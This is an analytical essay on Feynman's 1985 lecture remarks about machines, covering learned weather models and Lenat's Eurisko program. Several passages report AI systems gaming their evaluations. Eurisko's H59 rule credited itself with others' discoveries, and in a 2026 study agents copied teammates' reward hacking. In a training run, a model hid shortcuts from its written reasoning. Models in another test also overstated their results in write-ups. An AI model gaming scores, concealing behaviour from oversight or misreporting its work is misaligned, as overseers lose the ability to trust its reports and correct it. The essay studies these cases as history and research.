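Feynman used weather forecasting as an example of something machines would one day do better than people. He said forecasters look through old records for similar conditions, guess that the result will be similar, and add some physics and some "hocus-pocus". A computer could compare more cases, include more variables and still finish in time. He added, "We will have, however, given it the procedure."

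This view of forecasting was already old-fashioned in 1985. The US weather service had issued computer forecasts since 1955, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had done so since 1979. Their programs solved the equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture on a grid, step by step. Looking up similar days had worked badly, for the same reason as looking up pictures of Jack. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of Northern Hemisphere records and found no two days that were really alike.

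The newest forecasting programs learn from old records without looking for a matching day. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. It uses the current weather and the weather six hours earlier to predict the weather six hours ahead, and runs this step forty times to make a ten-day forecast. It was more accurate than ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead, and produced a forecast in less than a minute on one specialised chip.

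ECMWF put its own learned model, AIFS, into operation alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. It reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy, although AIFS uses a coarser grid. The US weather service followed in December 2025 with a model that needs 0.3% of the computing power of its physics-based equivalent. The American model predicts the tracks of tropical storms better at long range, but its first version was worse at predicting their strength. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that ECMWF's physics-based model was still better than learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

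Feynman's proviso fits the physics-based models exactly, since people wrote the equations into them. With AIFS, people supplied the records, the network's design and the rule for correcting its errors, and training produced the forecasting procedure. AIFS still involves physics, because the past weather in its training data is a reconstruction that combines observations with a physics-based model, and each new forecast starts from a similar estimate of the present weather.

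### Veisdal's reading

In the comments that accompany his transcript, Veisdal marvels at "just how close" Feynman gets to machine learning, and writes that the passage on Jane and Jack comes closer and closer to describing the problem that supervised learning later solved. Supervised learning means training on examples that come with the right answers, as in the five-dot table. Veisdal's claim is fair as far as the problem is concerned, but Feynman mentioned the labelled pictures of Jack as a plan that fails. He imagined a machine that compares the pictures, and did not mention one that adjusts itself until it gets them right.

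Veisdal also thinks that the remarks about light and distance implicitly address the bias–variance trade-off. For predictions of a number, statisticians write it as:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is a method's average error over many possible sets of training examples. Variance is how much its predictions change from one set to another. More flexible methods tend to have lower bias but higher variance, so reducing one often increases the other.

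This reading has some basis, because choosing the nearest stored picture is a very flexible method whose results depend heavily on which pictures are stored. But Feynman's difficulty was that the new picture differs from the old ones in ways unrelated to Jack's identity. In the five-dot example, counting mismatches fails because it treats a step to the right as a change of identity, and more pictures of Jack in the old position would not help. Feynman also never suggested that reducing one kind of error increases another, which is the point of the trade-off.

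Feynman said in the lecture that recognition was difficult for machines "at the present time" and that nobody knew how to do it quickly and automatically. He expected progress on fingerprints, but did not predict how anyone would solve the general problem. His hopes for neural networks are better evidence of foresight, since Mjolsness recalls that Feynman was particularly interested in their ability to recognise patterns.

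## Can a machine discover ideas by itself? Lenat's program and its two faults

The second questioner asked whether computers can discover new ideas and relationships by themselves. Feynman said it depended on what "by themselves" meant. Programs could already prove theorems in geometry, but only because somebody had turned the search for a proof into a definite procedure, which he called elaborate and dumb. He then asked what happens if the machine gets no such procedure, only heuristics such as "try an analogy" or "try an extreme case".

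Feynman thought that Lenat, who worked at Stanford University, had gone furthest in getting a machine to discover ideas by itself. In *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence*, he mentions a talk Lenat gave about the program, Eurisko, so he probably knew at least part of the story from hearing it. That may be why he correctly describes how Eurisko learned but gets many of the details wrong.

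### How Eurisko worked

Lenat's earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician), began with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, and rediscovered arithmetic and the prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries it started to produce nonsense, such as numbers that are both odd and even. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that heuristics written for sets did not suit the arithmetic AM had built from sets, and that his next program should be able to improve its own heuristics.

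*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes how the program stores every concept as a record with labelled entries. One entry, Worth, is a score from 0 to 1000, and another names the person or heuristic that created the record. Heuristics are records of the same kind, so one heuristic can change another as easily as it can change a design for a ship.

Lenat's best-known test was a war game in which players design fleets. He typed in 146 records describing the game and supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then repeated a loop:

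1. It changed the number, size or equipment of the ships and discarded designs that broke the rules.
2. It simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
3. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser, and wrote several general rules that would each have favoured the winner.
4. It checked those rules against earlier battles. If more than one survived, it built new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others.
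5. It revised the scores and used the surviving rules to guide the next changes.

Each ship had about fifty features with about ten possible values each, which gives some 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs. The first changes were random, but patterns then emerged, for example that more ships and smaller ships were better. An energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 because enough armour made a ship immune to it. The most general lesson was to choose a solution that was nearly, but not quite, extreme. Lenat reports 1,300 hours of computing and Johnson reports some 10,000 battles, which are consistent if each battle took about eight minutes.

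Eurisko learned about heuristics in the same way. In one run it replaced "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic called H12, so that it would apply more widely. The new version's conditions marked it as relevant more often, but it never was. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to make that replacement in a heuristic's conditions, stayed in the program permanently.

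Feynman described the scoring accurately. He said that if a heuristic helped produce a better navy, the program raised its score slightly and used it earlier the next time.

### The fleets of 1981 and 1982

In Feynman's version, people in California played a naval game with a fixed budget for ships, guns and armour. Lenat's program won the championship with one enormous battleship that carried all the armour. The organisers changed the rules, so the next year it won with 100,000 little boats, each with one gun. In the third year they did not let Lenat play.

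The real game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on spaceships. Lenat calls the task "naval fleet design" in his paper, so Feynman's description of the game is fair. The 1981 national tournament took place in San Mateo, California, and the 1982 one at the University of Maryland. Lenat told Johnson he had never played before he entered.

Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Its rivals typically had about twenty ships, each with one huge gun and little armour. Lenat gives the numbers for the most common course of a battle:

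| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | not given |

In the first exchange Eurisko lost three ships for every one it sank. But it lost only 16% of its fleet, while the opponent lost 25%. The opponent then had fewer guns for the next exchange, so Eurisko's advantage grew.

Feynman was therefore right about the armour but wrong about the battleship, since it was Eurisko's opponents who had a few big ships, and Eurisko beat them by having many more. Feynman's little boats resemble the 1982 fleet, most of which was very fast and had no armour. There cannot have been 100,000 of them if the 1981 limit of 100 ships still applied. His version also changes the lesson, because one battleship and 100,000 boats are both extreme solutions, while Eurisko had learned to stop just short of the extreme.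 As for the third year, Lenat told Johnson that the organisers "basically asked us not to compete again" and said they would end the tournaments if he won in 1983.

Feynman's biggest omission, given the the words "by themselves", is the help Lenat gave Eurisko. Lenat ran the program overnight on one or more Xerox workstations (Feynman remembered fifty machines). Each morning he removed heuristics he thought were invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divided the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and added that neither could have won alone. Malcolm Gladwell went further than Feynman in The New Yorker in 2009 and wrote that Lenat had given the program no advice.

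Lenat also acknowledged that Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules and perhaps had little application to real ships. For example, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough.

Eurisko found another loophole by accident. In one simulated battle, a tiny lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it, so Eurisko added such a ship to the fleet. Under the 1981 rules, the other ships could withdraw for repairs while the small one stayed in the battle. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that he could restart the battle this way for as long as he was losing. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

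### Doubts and the recovered code

Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, so other researchers had to rely largely on his papers. According to the forum post *Let's reimplement EURISKO* (2009), nobody had confirmed his results or even seriously tried. The post also raised the possibility that Eurisko was like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people. Kenneth Haase built his own discovery programs at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1980s and wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, but he did not repeat the fleet contest.

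The tournament wins are hard to doubt, since the game's own magazine published the 1981 results and the full design of the fleet. It is less clear how much of that design came from the program. The 60/40 division is Lenat's own estimate, and because of the daily human selection, an outsider cannot check it from the published account. Lenat had also become critical of AM, saying its success looked "much more like a fluke". Short pieces of code in Lisp, the language he used, happened to correspond to useful mathematical ideas, so even blind changes often gave good results.

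The code came to light in November 2023, three months after Lenat's death. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, by White_Flame, describes how he searched for file names printed in Lenat's thesis and found Lenat's files in an online archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computer. A password had protected them while Lenat was alive. Another programmer then ran Eurisko with almost no changes. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running it in Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the old programming system.

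This lets people inspect how Eurisko works, but it may not settle the question about the fleets. Lenat ran those experiments on Xerox machines, and a former colleague believes his work there is lost. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports that the recovered program has designed another winning fleet.

### The rule about who made the rules

The first fault Feynman described depends on the labels showing where each record came from. He said that Lenat came in one morning and found the program had made up a rule to ignore anything that came from him. The English transcript garbles this passage, but the summary in *Richard Feynman : 機械は思考できるか* gives the same sense. Feynman joked that the rule saved a lot of time.

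In Lenat's paper, the rule is the other way round. During what he calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. This heuristic was itself machine-made, so Eurisko eliminated it among the first, which solved the problem. Richard Forsyth told the same story in a 1984 book on expert systems, in a passage reproduced on Ralph Kenyon's website. Forsyth adds that the program had found that human rules tended to be better than its own.

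Lenat may have described a different incident in the talk, but the printed accounts support only his version. The difference affects Feynman's conclusion, because he took the fault as a crafty way of avoiding work. That description might fit a program that ignores its programmer's problems, but it doesn't fit one that deletes its own inventions because they have a poor record. Such a program has applied a reasonable generalization too widely.

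### The rule that took the credit

Feynman's account of the second fault is closer to the historical record. He said that heuristic 693 reached a score of 999 out of 1000 and seemed to solve every problem. According to Feynman, Lenat then looked at the heuristic and found that it was a rule to give heuristic 693 the credit whenever the program assigned credit.

In Lenat's paper the heuristic is H59, and its score is indeed 999. Whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Johnson describes a rule that searched for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator. In both accounts the rule falsifies the record of who did the work and the normal scoring then rewards it, whereas in Feynman's account the rule changes the scoring itself.

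Either way, the fault lies in credit assignment, which means deciding which of the rules used deserves the reward for a good result. In an invented example, rules A, B and P start at 500 points, and each success is worth 50. Only A and B contribute to the successes. The table gives the scores after ten successes.

| Rule | Honest scoring | P takes all the credit | P adds its name |
|---|---|---|---|
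| A | 750 | 500 | 667 |
| B | 750 | 500 | 667 |
| P | 500 | 1000 | 667 |

The middle case follows Feynman's version, in which P has the maximum score and A and B appear to have achieved nothing. The last column is closer to Lenat's, with the 50 points split equally among three names. P only ties with A and B there, but it can also add its name to other rules' successes. If C and D then succeed ten times, they also finish at 667, while P reaches 833. Since Eurisko generally preferred rules with a higher Worth, a useless rule could take up more and more of the program's time.

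Lenat found this kind of fault particularly hard to prevent because the rules could change any part of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Feynman does not mention this remedy.

### Are such faults "necessary weaknesses"?

Feynman said that both faults showed intelligence and that anyone who tried to build an intelligent machine would get "all kinds of crazy ways of avoiding labor". He concluded that intelligent machines were getting close but were showing "the necessary weaknesses of intelligence", in Open Culture's wording.

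H59 is poor evidence for this, because it could work without any idea of what Lenat wanted or of deceiving him. Eurisko produced many new rules, and any rule that happened to write its name in the right place would rise to the top, however stupid it was otherwise. Feynman's blind file clerk could follow such a rule. Lenat's protected code also stopped the cheating without making the rest of the program less capable, so the program's ability to alter the score explains the fault better than intelligence does.

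Protecting the score does not solve the whole problem, however. Eurisko could not alter the tournament's rules, but it still won with crews of 101. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The odd crews were a discovery for Lenat, whose objective was to win, but a fault for the organisers, who wanted plausible fleets. A more capable program can find more of these gaps between what a score measures and what people want, and to that extent Feynman was right to connect the weakness with intelligence.

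AI researchers now call the general problem reward hacking, which means raising a system's score without doing what the score was meant to measure. A study and a company report from late 2026 show that it persists and is hard to discourage. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Eurisko's rule had only exploited the scoring, but these agents also picked up cheating from each other.

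Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Lenat could find H59's trick by reading the rule, but a penalty like this one makes a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour.

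AI safety writers use Eurisko as an early example, but they generally don't get it from Feynman. A public list of such cases has one entry for the rule that inserted its name and one for the fleets. Both cite Johnson's article, and the second also names Lenat. Feynman told the story as a joke about machines acquiring human failings and did not warn of danger.

### Machine discovery in 2026

Lenat thought that programs like Eurisko would do best in fields people had hardly explored, as long as they could test their ideas by experiment or simulation. In elementary mathematics Eurisko found no powerful new heuristics, which he thought might be because so many great minds had already worked on it. In three-dimensional chip design, a new field, it found useful devices, about one for every 500 plausible candidates. According to LessWrong's article on Eurisko, people had to enter new concepts and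 starting heuristics for each field, and this led Lenat to begin Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge.

AI has since made discoveries in fields that people had explored thoroughly. As the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October 2026. The result implies that, for many problems of finding the best arrangement, beating the standard approximate methods even slightly is at least as hard as solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Aaronson adds that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. This checking is a definite procedure of the kind Feynman described, but nobody had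 a procedure for inventing the construction.

The next day, the research group Epoch AI reported a very different result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). Epoch asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. The models could run experiments, which cost thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method and still did not fully solve the task.

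The two results can't be compared directly, because the systems may have differed greatly in ability. One likely reason for the contrast is that Lean can check definitively whether a finished proof is correct, while a researcher looking for a training method has to decide which experiments to run and what their results mean. The models in Epoch's test also evaluated their own results poorly, and their write-ups overstated what they had achieved.
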